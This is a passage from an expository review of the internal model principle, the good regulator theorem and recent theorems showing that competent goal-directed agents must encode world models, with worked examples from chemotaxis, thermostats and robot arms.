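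The rewriting matters, because the internal model may not be any one component. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, give the example of a common type of biochemical circuit in which a signal u promotes a substance y directly and also promotes another substance, x, that holds y back. With all the constants set to 1, the equations are

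dx/dt = u − x
dy/dt = u/x − y

For any constant signal u, y returns to 1. Neither substance is itself a running total, but the combination z = y − log x changes at the rate 1 − y, so it adds up the deviations of y from its target and comes to rest at 1 − log u. A biologist who measured the two substances separately could easily miss this integrator.

### How bacteria adapt

The best-known biological case is chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria towards useful chemicals. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends, so it compares them over time, tumbling less often when the concentration of an attractant rises. According to Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of an online textbook, the cell's steady tumbling rate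 stays the same over five orders of magnitude of background concentration. If it didn't, a high background would suppress tumbling altogether and the cell could no longer steer.

The mechanism works like the arm's integrator:

1. Attractant binds to receptors on the cell and quickly lowers the activity of an enzyme that triggers tumbling.
2. Another enzyme, CheR, adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors at a constant rate. The tags raise the activity again.
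3. A third enzyme, CheB, removes tags, but only from active receptors. When activity is low, it removes fewer than CheR adds, and the number of tags grows.
4. The number stops changing only when removal balances addition. That happens at one particular level of activity, whatever the concentration outside.

The number of tags therefore accumulates the difference between the actual activity and its usual level. Once it settles, it reflects the background concentration. Biocircuits shows why CheB must act only on active receptors. If it also removed tags from inactive ones, the final activity would depend on the concentration, and the cell could adapt exactly only if its enzyme levels happened to be right for that particular change in concentration.

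Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested how far adaptation depends on such details. They engineered bacteria whose production of CheR they could adjust, added a large dose of attractant, and observed their tumbling under a microscope. As CheR rose from 0.4 to 5.7 times its normal amount, the adaptation time fell from about 22 minutes to one, and the steady tumbling rate more than tripled. The precision of adaptation, which is 1 when tumbling returns exactly to its earlier rate, stayed between about 0.8 and 1.2 with no clear trend. Cells with no CheR did not tumble.

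These results fit integral control but do not by themselves identify an integrator. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that a leading model of the pathway has integral control built into its structure, and argued that any robust mechanism for perfect adaptation must have it in some form. Sontag found an explicit integrator in another published model of the pathway. He saw no point in applying his theorem to a model where the integrator was already visible, and thought the theorem would be more useful for choosing between possible models of a system that biologists had seen adapt.

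The theorems apply to perfect regulation, but real bacteria do not adapt perfectly. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, measured the activity of the pathway directly and found that recovery became less complete as the attractant concentration rose. This is probably because each receptor has only four or five places for tags, which limits how much the integrator can compensate. In simulations, moderately imprecise cells climbed towards an attractant almost as fast as perfect ones, though they gathered less tightly at the peak.

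In chemotaxis, the cell's own movement causes most of the changes it senses. A bacterium swimming through a still drop of sugar water, for example, meets a rising concentration only because it is moving. The tagging mechanism responds the same way when an experimenter adds more attractant, so the cell finds food without distinguishing the changes it causes from other changes.

### What the controller needs to know about its body

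These theorems require a controller to copy only the dynamics of the exosystem, which by definition evolves independently of the controller. When the arm jolts its own sensor by braking, the jolt depends on the arm's commands, so it belongs to the plant and the theorems do not require a copy of it. Part of the agent's body could count as exosystem if it ran independently of the controller. For example, if a cooling fan inside the arm shook the cup at a constant frequency, the controller would need an oscillator at that frequency. It would need the same oscillator if the fan stood on the table, so the oscillator would not identify the fan as part of the arm.

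The theorems also don't require the controller to have a detailed body model. The integrator removes the tilt whether b is 1 or 2, and the controller doesn't need to store which it is. The integrator's final value is d/(9b), so doubling the motor's strength has the same effect on it as halving the breeze, and b can't be inferred from that value alone. Similarly, according to *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, the central properties of the bacterium's response to changing concentrations depend only on the tagging mechanism, and not on how the signal reaches the motor or acts on it.

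Bin and colleagues state that the internal model principle does not cover models that predict the plant's behavior from copies of its commands. The main reasons for building such models are instead delay and noise. Neuroscientists can apply both ideas to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Many think it predicts the body's movements, while a monograph by the control theorist Broucke investigates whether it models signals from the environment.

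In nonlinear systems, the internal model can depend on the plant as well as on the outside world. Suppose the push on the cup varied as the cube of the wind speed, and the wind speed was sin t. The motor would have to cancel sin³t, which equals (3 sin t − sin 3t)/4, so the controller would need a second oscillator at three times the wind's frequency. The extra frequency comes from the way the wind acts on the cup. Bin and colleagues explain that, in general, the controller must be able to generate the command that holds the error at zero. In a linear system this command contains only the exosystem's frequencies, but in a nonlinear one it also depends on the plant's equations. They also cite a proof that no controller with a finite number of variables can keep the error of a nonlinear system at exactly zero under arbitrary changes to the plant. Real robot arms are nonlinear, so their designers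 usually have to accept approximate regulation or let the controller adjust its internal model as it runs.

Even in the linear case, the designer needs some knowledge of the plant. Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014), in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, divide the design problem into two parts: building the exosystem's dynamics into the controller, and making the closed loop stable. The designer needs knowledge of the plant mainly for the second. With gains of 9, the arm's loop is stable for every positive value of b. If a technician connects the motor backwards, b becomes negative, and every correction tips the cup further. The designer must therefore know which way the wrist turns when given a positive command.

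Lag makes the requirement stricter. Suppose the motor takes about a second to respond and the controller uses only the integrator, with the rule u = −1.5z. The loop is stable only if 1.5 × b is less than 2. With b = 1 the tilt still dies away, but with b = 2 the cup swings more and more widely until it spills. The designer now needs an upper limit for b and an estimate of the lag.

The controller need not store any of these facts. The designer uses them once, to choose the gains, and the finished program contains only the gains. An engineer who found a gain of 1.5 in the program, and knew the length of the lag and that the arm worked, could infer only that b, the strength of the wrist, lies between 0 and 4/3.

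## Whether the model is really there

Thobani accepts Wonham's proof but denies that the match it establishes between controller and exosystem amounts to a model. He makes what philosophers call a triviality argument, which attacks a definition by showing how many things meet it by accident. He tests two criteria from Wonham's conclusion. The controller must have a rule of its own that takes it from each state to the next, and different exosystem states must correspond to different controller states. These criteria are stricter than anything in the good regulator theorem, so if too many things meet them, too many also meet Conant and Ashby's mapping requirement.

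### A bicycle spring and a rock

Thobani's first example is a bicycle with front suspension on uneven ground. The ground under the wheel is the exosystem, the frame is the plant and the suspension spring is the controller. The exosystem's state is the height of the ground and how much that height is about to change. The spring's state is its length and how much that length is about to change. Thobani assumes that each change in height is half the one before, and that the ground stays level after the first change smaller than 0.1. A rise of 0.4 is therefore followed by rises of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and then by level ground. Regulation counts as perfect when the frame stops moving up and down.

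The height of the ground determines the length of the spring, and different heights give different lengths. The spring therefore inherits a rule from the ground. Both criteria and all four of Wonham's assumptions hold.

Thobani gives two reasons for denying that the spring models the ground. Nothing uses the spring's length to predict anything, since its match with the height of the ground is a by-product of the ground pushing on it. A rider could measure the spring to work out the height of the ground, but only directly under the wheel. If someone lifted the bicycle, the spring would not simulate the rest of the track.

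An obvious reply is to tighten the criteria by requiring that the exosystem have no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect, and that the two still match. Thobani answers that people who cite the principle as evidence for models in the brain do not check whether the brain is cut off from its surroundings in this way. He also argues that a rock would still meet the stricter criteria.

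The rock lies on a beach where high and low waves alternate. It contains a clock, meaning some physical process, such as the rock's emission of radiation, that is in a different state at every moment. Thobani takes the clock from the philosopher David Chalmers, who used it in a debate about whether a rock could count as running a computer program. At time 0 a wave hits the rock and moves it permanently, up the beach if the wave is high or down to the seabed if it is low.

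| First wave | Where the rock lies | Waves at even times | Waves at odd times |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Beach | High | Low |
| Low | Seabed | Low | High |

We can sort the rock's states into two groups. One contains "on the beach at an even time" and "on the seabed at an odd time", and the other contains the remaining combinations. The rock moves back and forth between the groups exactly in step with the waves, although no wave has touched it since the first. It meets the stricter criteria, but it still isn't a model of the waves in any ordinary sense.

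Thobani thinks nobody could use the rock as a model of the sea, because they would need to know which group the rock was in without looking at the sea, and the clock never repeats, so a list of the states in each group would be infinitely long. But waves this simple don't require a list. Anyone who could tell the time from the clock would only have to check whether it was odd or even. With more complicated waves, they would have to calculate the present wave from the first one and the time elapsed, and then they would be doing the modelling themselves.

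A defender of the principle can also point out that the rock regulates nothing. It fits the conclusion of Wonham's theorem without meeting the assumptions, whereas the bicycle fits both. The theorem still holds as mathematics, but its conclusion about controllers is weak enough to be true of a rock. Some controllers that meet the criteria do far more, such as the oscillator that drove the robot arm's motor while the tilt sensor read zero. Thobani allows that such systems may have genuine models, but he objects that the criteria don't distinguish them from systems without models.

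They leave out Thobani's own requirement, that an agent can use the model's predictions. *From Maps to Metabolism* makes a similar distinction when it denies that the good regulator theorem shows the model to be causally active. Enactivists, who explain minds by an organism's activity and distrust internal representations, would reject Thobani's requirement. He replies that they then need some other way to exclude springs and rocks. He would like a new internal model principle that states precisely when an agent needs a model in his sense. *seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, a post by a research fellow in agent foundations, starts from a related hope, that the principle might let us infer something about a system's structure from the behaviour that some process has selected for.

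### The principle as belief updating

Another response is to keep the weak sense of "model" and define it precisely. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) compare this sense with the models of cognitive science, where a brain is supposed to hold beliefs and revise them as evidence arrives. On their definition, M models X if it behaves like a simplified X, meaning that we can assign a state of M to every state of X, using all of M's states, so that the assignment stays correct as both systems change.

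Their main step is to read this assignment backwards. Each state of M corresponds to a set of states of X, and an observer can treat that set as a belief that X is in one of those states. These beliefs separate possible states from impossible ones but don't assign probabilities. For example, when the agent following a target round a ring of twelve squares is on square 5, the observer attributes to it the belief that the target is on square 5. One step later, the attributed belief is that the target is on square 6. If the target also carried a lamp that alternated between red and green, and the agent's position didn't depend on the colour, the belief would be "square 5, red or green".

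Baltieri and colleagues prove that such beliefs always change as a consistent reasoner's would. But the reasoning is very simple and doesn't use observations, because Wonham's principle assumes that the controller runs by itself once the error is zero. They consider this a strong assumption. A controller that keeps a noisy system within some margin violates it, because the controller has to keep reacting to the noise.

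They have more serious doubts about Wonham's requirement that each state of the exosystem end up paired with exactly one state of everything else. They find this requirement hard to justify, and they prove a version of the principle without it. In that version, the controller models the full system, which consists of the environment, the plant and the controller itself.

This is the first result covered here in which the controller is among the things it models, but only in a trivial sense. The assignment from the full system to the controller reads off the controller's own state and ignores the rest. A controller in state 7 therefore gets the belief "the controller is in state 7, and everything else is in some condition compatible with that". The first half would be true of any object. Baltieri and colleagues stress that a model of this kind is a map in an outside theorist's description,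 as opposed to a mechanism inside the controller. When they restore Wonham's requirement, the controller models only the environment.

### A thermostat with beliefs

Virgo and colleagues, the same four people, then dropped the principle's assumptions. Their agent may see only part of its environment and never has to stop reacting to it. At each time step, the agent's state determines its action, and its state and the next sensor reading together determine its next state. Computer scientists call this a Moore machine. The environment is a Mealy machine, meaning that its state and the agent's action together determine both its next state and the sensor reading.

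A thermostat with two states, ON and OFF, is enough to show how the theorem works. Suppose the room's temperature is always a whole number of degrees, and it rises by one degree in each step with heating and falls by one degree in each step without. After each change, the sensor reads "cold" at 19°C or below, "warm" at 22°C or above, and "middle" in between. The thermostat goes to ON after "cold", goes to OFF after "warm", and keeps its current state after "middle".

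An observer now chooses a good set, which contains every combination of agent and environment that counts as success. Here that means every combination with a temperature from 19°C to 22°C. Some of these lead out of the good set. If the thermostat is ON at 22°C, for example, the room reaches 23°C at the next step. A regulating set is a non-empty collection of good combinations that the system never leaves once inside. The largest one here has six members, which form a cycle: ON at 19, 20 and 21, then OFF at 22, 21 and 20, and back to ON at 19.

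The belief map attributes a belief to each state of the thermostat, namely the set of temperatures that occur with that state in the regulating set. These are 19, 20 and 21 for ON, and 20, 21 and 22 for OFF. The next table shows whether the beliefs change as they should.

| State and belief | Possible after one step | Reading | Temperatures that fit | New state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ON: 19, 20, 21 | 20, 21, 22 | Middle | 20, 21 | ON: 19, 20, 21 |
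| ON: 19, 20, 21 | 20, 21, 22 | Warm | 22 | OFF: 20, 21, 22 |
| OFF: 20, 21, 22 | 19, 20, 21 | Middle | 20, 21 | OFF: 20, 21, 22 |
| OFF: 20, 21, 22 | 19, 20, 21 | Cold | 19 | ON: 19, 20, 21 |

In every row, the new belief includes all the temperatures that fit the reading. It may also include others, because the definition permits forgetting. In the first row, a careful reasoner could rule out 19, but the thermostat has no spare state to record this.

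The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set, exactly when its attributed beliefs change consistently, at least one state has a non-empty belief, and no belief includes a condition that the goal rules out. The proof is short because the belief map is the regulating set sorted by the agent's state. If the system never leaves the regulating set, the beliefs change consistently, which means that whenever the environment is in one of the conditions listed under the agent's present state, it will next be in one of those listed under the agent's next state. The other two requirements correspond to the regulating set being non-empty and lying inside the good set.

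So the conclusion is hardly more than the premise in another notation, which is why the theorem needs so few assumptions. It does exclude some cases. If an electrician crossed the thermostat's wires, so that "cold" switched the heating off and "warm" switched it on, the room would leave the range from any starting point, and there would be no regulating set to turn into beliefs. But if an observer decided that the goal was to keep the room at 22°C or above, the crossed thermostat would count as a good regulator, provided the room started warm. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the observer, who chooses the goal and the regulating set as well as the agent's boundary. Even the environment that the beliefs are about doesn't have to be the real one.

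The theorem also covers the doorstop mentioned earlier, whose one unchanging belief is the whole regulating set, however complicated the movements at the door. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a model is less trivial the more the agent and its environment are intertwined, but they have no measure of this yet. They disagree with Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers might as well begin by building a model, partly because researchers have built many working machines with no apparent model.

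The distinction between trivial and non-trivial models isn't the one Thobani wants. His bicycle spring counts as a non-trivial model because each of its lengths corresponds to a different ground height, yet nothing uses that correspondence.

### When the goal is the agent's own condition

The good set can also concern the agent itself. Suppose a solar-powered robot has a battery that holds up to two units of charge, and the observer counts the charge as the agent's state. Days and nights alternate. Each day adds one unit unless the battery is full, and each night uses one. The goal is to keep the charge above zero.

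A robot that begins a night with one unit will fail. The other three combinations form a regulating set: one unit at the start of a day, two at the start of a day, and two at the start of a night. The belief attributed to the robot is therefore "it is day" when it has one unit and "it is day or night" when it has two. These beliefs are entirely about the sun, even though the goal concerns only the battery.

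The same holds for every self-regulating agent in the framework. This counts against the four-step argument where it looks most plausible, in the idea that an agent that regulates itself would need a model of itself.

Virgo and colleagues prove that good self-regulation can be described fully without any belief about the agent's own state. This does not show that self-regulating agents lack self-models, because the belief map is defined to list only conditions of the environment, which excludes such beliefs from the start.

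The observer can also change the answer by moving the boundary between agent and environment. Suppose the agent is only the robot's control program, and the battery belongs to the environment. The program does the same thing day and night, so it needs only one state, like a doorstop. Its unchanging belief now covers the battery's charge as well as the sun. One observer can therefore attribute to the robot a non-trivial model of the sun, and another a trivial model of the sun and the battery, without either being mistaken.

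Virgo and colleagues mention ways to make such choices less arbitrary. One is to examine every possible boundary and goal. Another, taken from biology, is to define the good set as all the states in which the system still exists. They have proved the theorem only for systems without randomness, and they say that extending it to systems with randomness is not straightforward.

### Regulation as compression

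Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, defines a model by the information that two things share, which doesn't require matching up their states. He uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a record x by K(x), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself can print the results of a million coin tosses.

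Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as two programs that exchange signals. The information they share is

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

where K(W,R) is the length of the shortest description of both together. M(W:R) is thus the number of bits saved by describing them jointly. In Ruffini's sense, the regulator contains a model of the world if this number is greater than zero, apart from small corrections.

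He measures regulation by how much simpler it makes the record of the outcome. Imagine a log of a house's temperature over a winter. With the heating off, it follows the weather and is hard to compress. A thermostat turns it into a regular pattern. The gap is

Δ = K(log without the regulator) − K(log with it)

The toy room from the second-to-last example would give a gap of about zero, because a room that cools by exactly one degree per step is already simple to describe. Ruffini therefore advises choosing a record that is complex when the regulator is off.

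His main theorem concerns someone who sees the regulated log x and asks which world and regulator produced it. For any candidate pair,

P(W,R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

where C is a constant. The derivation has four steps:

1. Before any evidence, a program of length n gets a weight of 2^(−n). After the observer sees x, a pair that produces it has a probability of roughly 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)).
2. By the definition of M, K(W,R) equals K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R).
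3. The world can produce the unregulated log without help, so K(W) is at least about as large as the complexity of that log.
4. The exponent is therefore at most about M(W:R) − Δ − K(R). Since K(R) is never negative, Ruffini leaves it out.

If the gap is 30 bits and the regulator and the world share 10 bits, the bound is about a millionth of C. Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world.

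That conclusion is too strong. A regulator cannot share more information than it contains, so M(W:R) can exceed K(R) by no more than a small correction. The term left out in step 4 therefore cancels whatever M(W:R) adds. As Ruffini notes, more shared information raises the probability when K(W) and K(R) are held fixed. But a very short regulator can share almost no information and still be as probable as the full bound allows.

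Suppose a radio plays static and the regulator holds down the mute button. The recording is incompressible without the regulator and silent with it, so the gap in complexity is about as large as the recording. Yet the regulator's program is just "press mute", which contains almost nothing about the radio. A longer recording makes each particular stretch of static less probable, but there are correspondingly more possible stretches, so "some static and a mute button" does not become exponentially unlikely as an explanation. The reset button that returned Conant and Ashby's dial to zero raised the same problem. Ruffini accepts in an appendix that one run with the regulator and one without cannot certify that the regulator and the system share any information, so he argues from probabilities.

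Even when M(W:R) is large, it is a single total for the whole regulator. Ruffini's world includes both the plant P and the exosystem E, and the total divides into two parts:

M(W:R) = M(P:R) + M(E:R | P)

The information a regulator shares with its world has two parts, information about the plant and whatever the regulator adds about the exosystem. The theorem constrains only their sum, and Ruffini describes himself as agnostic about what a regulator needs to model. An ordinary thermostat shares a little of each with its world, such as that heating raises the temperature (the plant) and that the weather changes slowly (the exosystem). If a robot's body is part of the plant, the shared information could be about its motors, the wind or both.

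The total also doesn't show where in the regulator the information is, or whether the regulator uses it to predict anything. A switching temperature that an engineer tuned to suit the room would count just as a map of the house would. The measure is symmetrical, so it doesn't show whether an engineer tuned the thermostat to the room or a builder designed the room around the thermostat.

Someone also has to decide what belongs to the regulator. The journal version of *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026) suggests trying different boundaries and looking for those that give the largest gap. A later preprint, *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026), allows the regulator that keeps a thing in existence to lie anywhere in the combined system of the thing and its surroundings. It counts the thing as an agent only if the regulator is inside the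 thing, which it calls self-regulation. Even then, M(W:R) compares the regulator with the world it acts on. It can include facts about the agent's body if the observer has put the body in W, but it does not measure what the regulator contains about how it decides.

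## What competent learning agents must know

Wentworth's repaired theorem requires a regulator to store a model only if the regulator decides perfectly, which no real agent does. Since 2024, machine-learning researchers have proved several theorems about what an agent must have learned if it has an imperfect, measurable level of competence.

Most of the recent results build on or respond to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). Richens and colleagues asked whether intelligent behaviour needs a model at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that it does not, because the world is its own best model, and engineers have since built capable agents without giving them one. Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals has nevertheless learned how its environment works. Anyone who can query the agent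 can compute this knowledge from its choices.

### Goals, failure rate and depth

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two possible actions. P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Suppose the robot arm's open gripper is above an empty plastic cup. If closing the gripper secures the cup seven times in ten, then P = 0.7 for that state, action and outcome. Together, these probabilities make up the transition function, which is enough to simulate the environment. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of this function. For Conant and Ashby's dial, the world model is the sixteen-entry table of what each action would do, not just the four-entry list of what to do.

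The theorem assumes that the probabilities stay constant, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always observes the full state. The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning that it chooses its actions based on the goal it is given and what has happened so far. If both are the same, it always makes the same choice.

The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step, or eventually. These can be combined into sequences and either-or goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

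The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best policy's chance. If the best policy would get the machine repaired or reported 90% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must do so at least 72% of the time.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof uses either-or goals that make the agent bet on its environment. In this example, the arm has to try its grip ten times, and there are two ways to succeed. It can press a green button first and then secure the cup at most k times, or press a red button first and then secure it more than k times. It must choose a button before the first attempt, so the better choice depends on P. With P = 0.7, the chances are:

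| k | At most k successes (green) | More than k successes (red) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

If an engineer sets this goal with k = 0, then k = 1 and so on, the arm will switch from red to green at k = 7. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. The engineer only has to watch the arm's first move, not its attempts to grip. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

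An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. With δ = 0.2, the arm can press the worse button only if that button's chance of success is at least 80% of the better one's, and none of the choices in the table is that close. With δ = 0.4, the threshold drops to 60%. The arm could then press red at k = 7, because 0.38 is about 62% of 0.62, and the estimate would be 0.8.

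In general, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

A goal with N attempts has a depth n of 2N + 1, because it has one sub-goal for the first move and two for each attempt. With 25 attempts, n = 51, so if P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most √(0.5/40), or about 0.11. Reducing this bound to 0.01 would take a depth of 6,251. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate, recoverable model if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals.

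The bound is weak for rare events. If a motor jams one time in a hundred, the bound allows an error of about 0.022 at the same depth and failure rate, more than twice the true probability. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard without having learned how often its motor jams.

### A test on agents that had models

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then questioned them using goals of different depths. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included:

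| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every level of training, the agents failed completely on some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The procedure still worked well on average, and its error fell roughly as the inverse square root of the depth the agents could handle. Deeper questions barely helped with the least-trained agents, presumably because there was little more to learn from them.

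The agents in this experiment were model-based, meaning that each learned a transition function and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone. The claim that an agent built without a model will acquire one is supported here by the proof, not by the experiment.

### When no such model is necessary

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents with one-step goals. Even if an agent is optimal at every goal it must achieve at the next step, its choices reveal nothing about any individual transition probability. It only needs to know which action is best for each set of target states. If the arm must be holding the cup one step from now, it should close the gripper whether this works 30% or 99% of the time, as long as nothing else works better.

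The proof considers an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so no procedure can narrow a probability down from the full range of 0 to 1. People who want an agent to know less could therefore give it a short horizon, though a one-step agent could still have learned more than competence requires.

Agents with a single fixed goal, such as the integrator that holds a cup upright in a breeze, also fall outside the main theorem. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an optimal policy for one goal reveals about the environment. They assumed that all possible transition functions were equally likely at the start. Learning which policy is optimal for a given reward then provides a number of bits equal to the number of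 states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions.

For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities. Writing down the policy as a list with one action for each state takes exactly the same number of bits. This list is close to Conant and Ashby's mapping, and the bit count shows how little information it contains. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form the information takes inside the agent.

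### Limits, extensions and replies

Richens and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. Their theorem covers only fully observed environments, and it proves that the policy encodes a recoverable model, but not that the agent uses it. An engineer could calculate the right button for every value of k in advance and store the answers in the arm as a list. Someone could work out from the list that P is about 0.7, but the arm would never predict anything.

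Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the requirement of full observation and allowed agents to choose at random, provided δ is below one half. His result holds even for an agent whose sensors always give the same reading, because the goals concern the real state of the environment and have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts without noticing, so it has to get only its first move right. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned what the agent observes, an agent with uninformative sensors could be optimal while knowing nothing about the environment. He also suspects that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

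Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the worst-case failure rate with an average one, which is easier to measure and closer to how real agents perform. His agents bet on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Even-money bets reveal only whether the agent's choices favour the event or its absence, so a probability of 0.6 looks the same as one of 0.9. Having the agent choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with a range of known odds reveals the probability itself. Nayebi stresses that what an agent must know depends on its tasks, so no theorem of this kind can show that it must keep a distinction its goals never test.

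Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to assuming one failure rate for all goals. They proved that if an agent is suboptimal and its choices depend only on the current state and the goal, its failure rate cannot stay under any fixed limit below 1 at every depth. For example, an agent with 99% of the best possible chance of achieving each of 100 independent sub-goals has only about 37% of the best possible chance of achieving them all. The proof does not cover agents that remember how much of a sequence they have completed, and this memory is a large advantage when pursuing deep goals.

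Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, so the arm could pass for its grip but fail for its wrist. Their procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can be used to check what an agent has learned but not to discover anything new about the environment. Their bound on the error also includes a term that does not shrink with depth, which is about 0.08 when P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2.

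### Agents in changed environments

All these theorems keep the environment fixed. The earlier *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) covers agents whose environment can change, for example through a shift in the value of some variable. It proves that if an agent does nearly as well as possible across a large enough set of such changes, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the environment, which shows what influences what and how strongly. The model becomes exact as the agent becomes optimal. The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when a program diagnoses a disease from a scan. This assumption fails for a robot arm that moves objects. In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to agents whose actions do change the environment. Richens and colleagues later noted that adapting to new environments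 takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. In a fixed environment, an agent may never need to know which of two variables that change together causes the other.

Richens and Everitt let the policy depend on which change has occurred. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) studied agents that have to find this out themselves. Each episode takes place under one of several hidden conditions, which affect what the agent's actions do. The agent sees the current state, stores something about its history in memory, and chooses its action based on its memory and goal.

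Now suppose that two hidden conditions, A and B, lead to the same observed state but call for different actions there. An agent whose memory was the same in both cases would behave the same way in both, and would do badly in at least one. Yamin and colleagues turned this observation into a lower bound that uses five quantities:

- ρ is the lowest probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the shared state at the relevant step.
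- t is the number of that step, which can differ between the two conditions.
- γ is the discount, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one.
- g is the value gap, the least that a wrong action in the shared state costs compared with a right one.
- ε is the most that the agent's total value falls short of the best possible, under any condition and for any goal.

The proof has four steps:

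1. If the agent takes a wrong action in the shared state with probability w, it loses at least ργᵗgw in total value.
2. The loss cannot be more than ε, so w is at most η = ε/(ργᵗg).
3. The agent therefore takes an action that is right for A with probability at least 1 − η under A. Under B, it takes such an action with probability at most η, because no action is right for both.
4. The state and the goal are the same in both cases, so only the memory can account for the difference.

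Writing η(A) and η(B) for the values of η under the two conditions, the distributions of the agent's memory must differ by at least

1 − η(A) − η(B)

The measure of difference is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If the formula gives a negative number, the theorem does not require the distributions to differ.

### The fork test

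Yamin and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a simulated corridor that leads to a fork. The agent is given the goal of reaching the end of either the upper or the lower branch. In half the conditions, the controls for up and down are swapped, and nothing in the corridor shows whether they are.

A neural network without memory reached the right end in only 19% of tests. Taking a branch at random every time would have given 50%, but the contradictory training often left the network stuck at the fork. A network that also received its last few states and actions succeeded 88% of the time, and two recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, succeeded 75% and 78% of the time. A network without memory that received the hidden condition as an input succeeded every time. A recurrent network that received it succeeded only 78% of the time, so the recurrent networks'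 failures probably came more from training than from missing information.

The researchers then tried to read the hidden condition from the networks' internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, they could not do this for any network they examined. After a network had entered a branch and come back, they could read the condition with 97% to 100% accuracy in the networks with memory, but only at chance (50%) in the one without.

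The networks with memory stored the hidden condition once they had evidence of it. These results do not strictly test the bound, because ε compares the agent with one that knows the condition from the start. No agent could know the condition on its first visit to the fork, so none could be near-optimal enough for the theorem to apply.

Yamin and colleagues also proved that an observer can decode the local transition probabilities from the memory if the memory contains enough information to predict the value of goals that probe the next step. This is a strong assumption, because predicting those values already amounts to predicting what each action will do. In the fork test, access to one recurrent network's memory cut a decoder's errors about the next position from 46% to 17%.

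### Applying the theorems to a body

Richens and colleagues and Yamin and colleagues do not apply these theorems to self-models. The application that follows is an extension of their results.

If the state includes the agent's body, the recovered model includes it too. The state of a walking robot might consist of its joint angles, battery charge and position. The transition function contains the probability that a given motor command moves a given joint from one angle to another. So if the robot is competent at enough deep goals that involve its posture, anyone who can query it can recover a model of its body from its choices. The model describes how the body responds and need not list the lengths of its limbs. The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which rules out bodies that can break beyond repair.

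The recovered model doesn't necessarily separate the body from everything else. The arm's 0.7 chance of securing the cup depends on how worn its fingers are and how slippery the cup is. Worn fingers on a rough cup could give the same probability as new fingers on a smooth one. If the state describes neither the fingers' wear nor the cup's surface, we can't tell from the probability alone how much is due to the arm.

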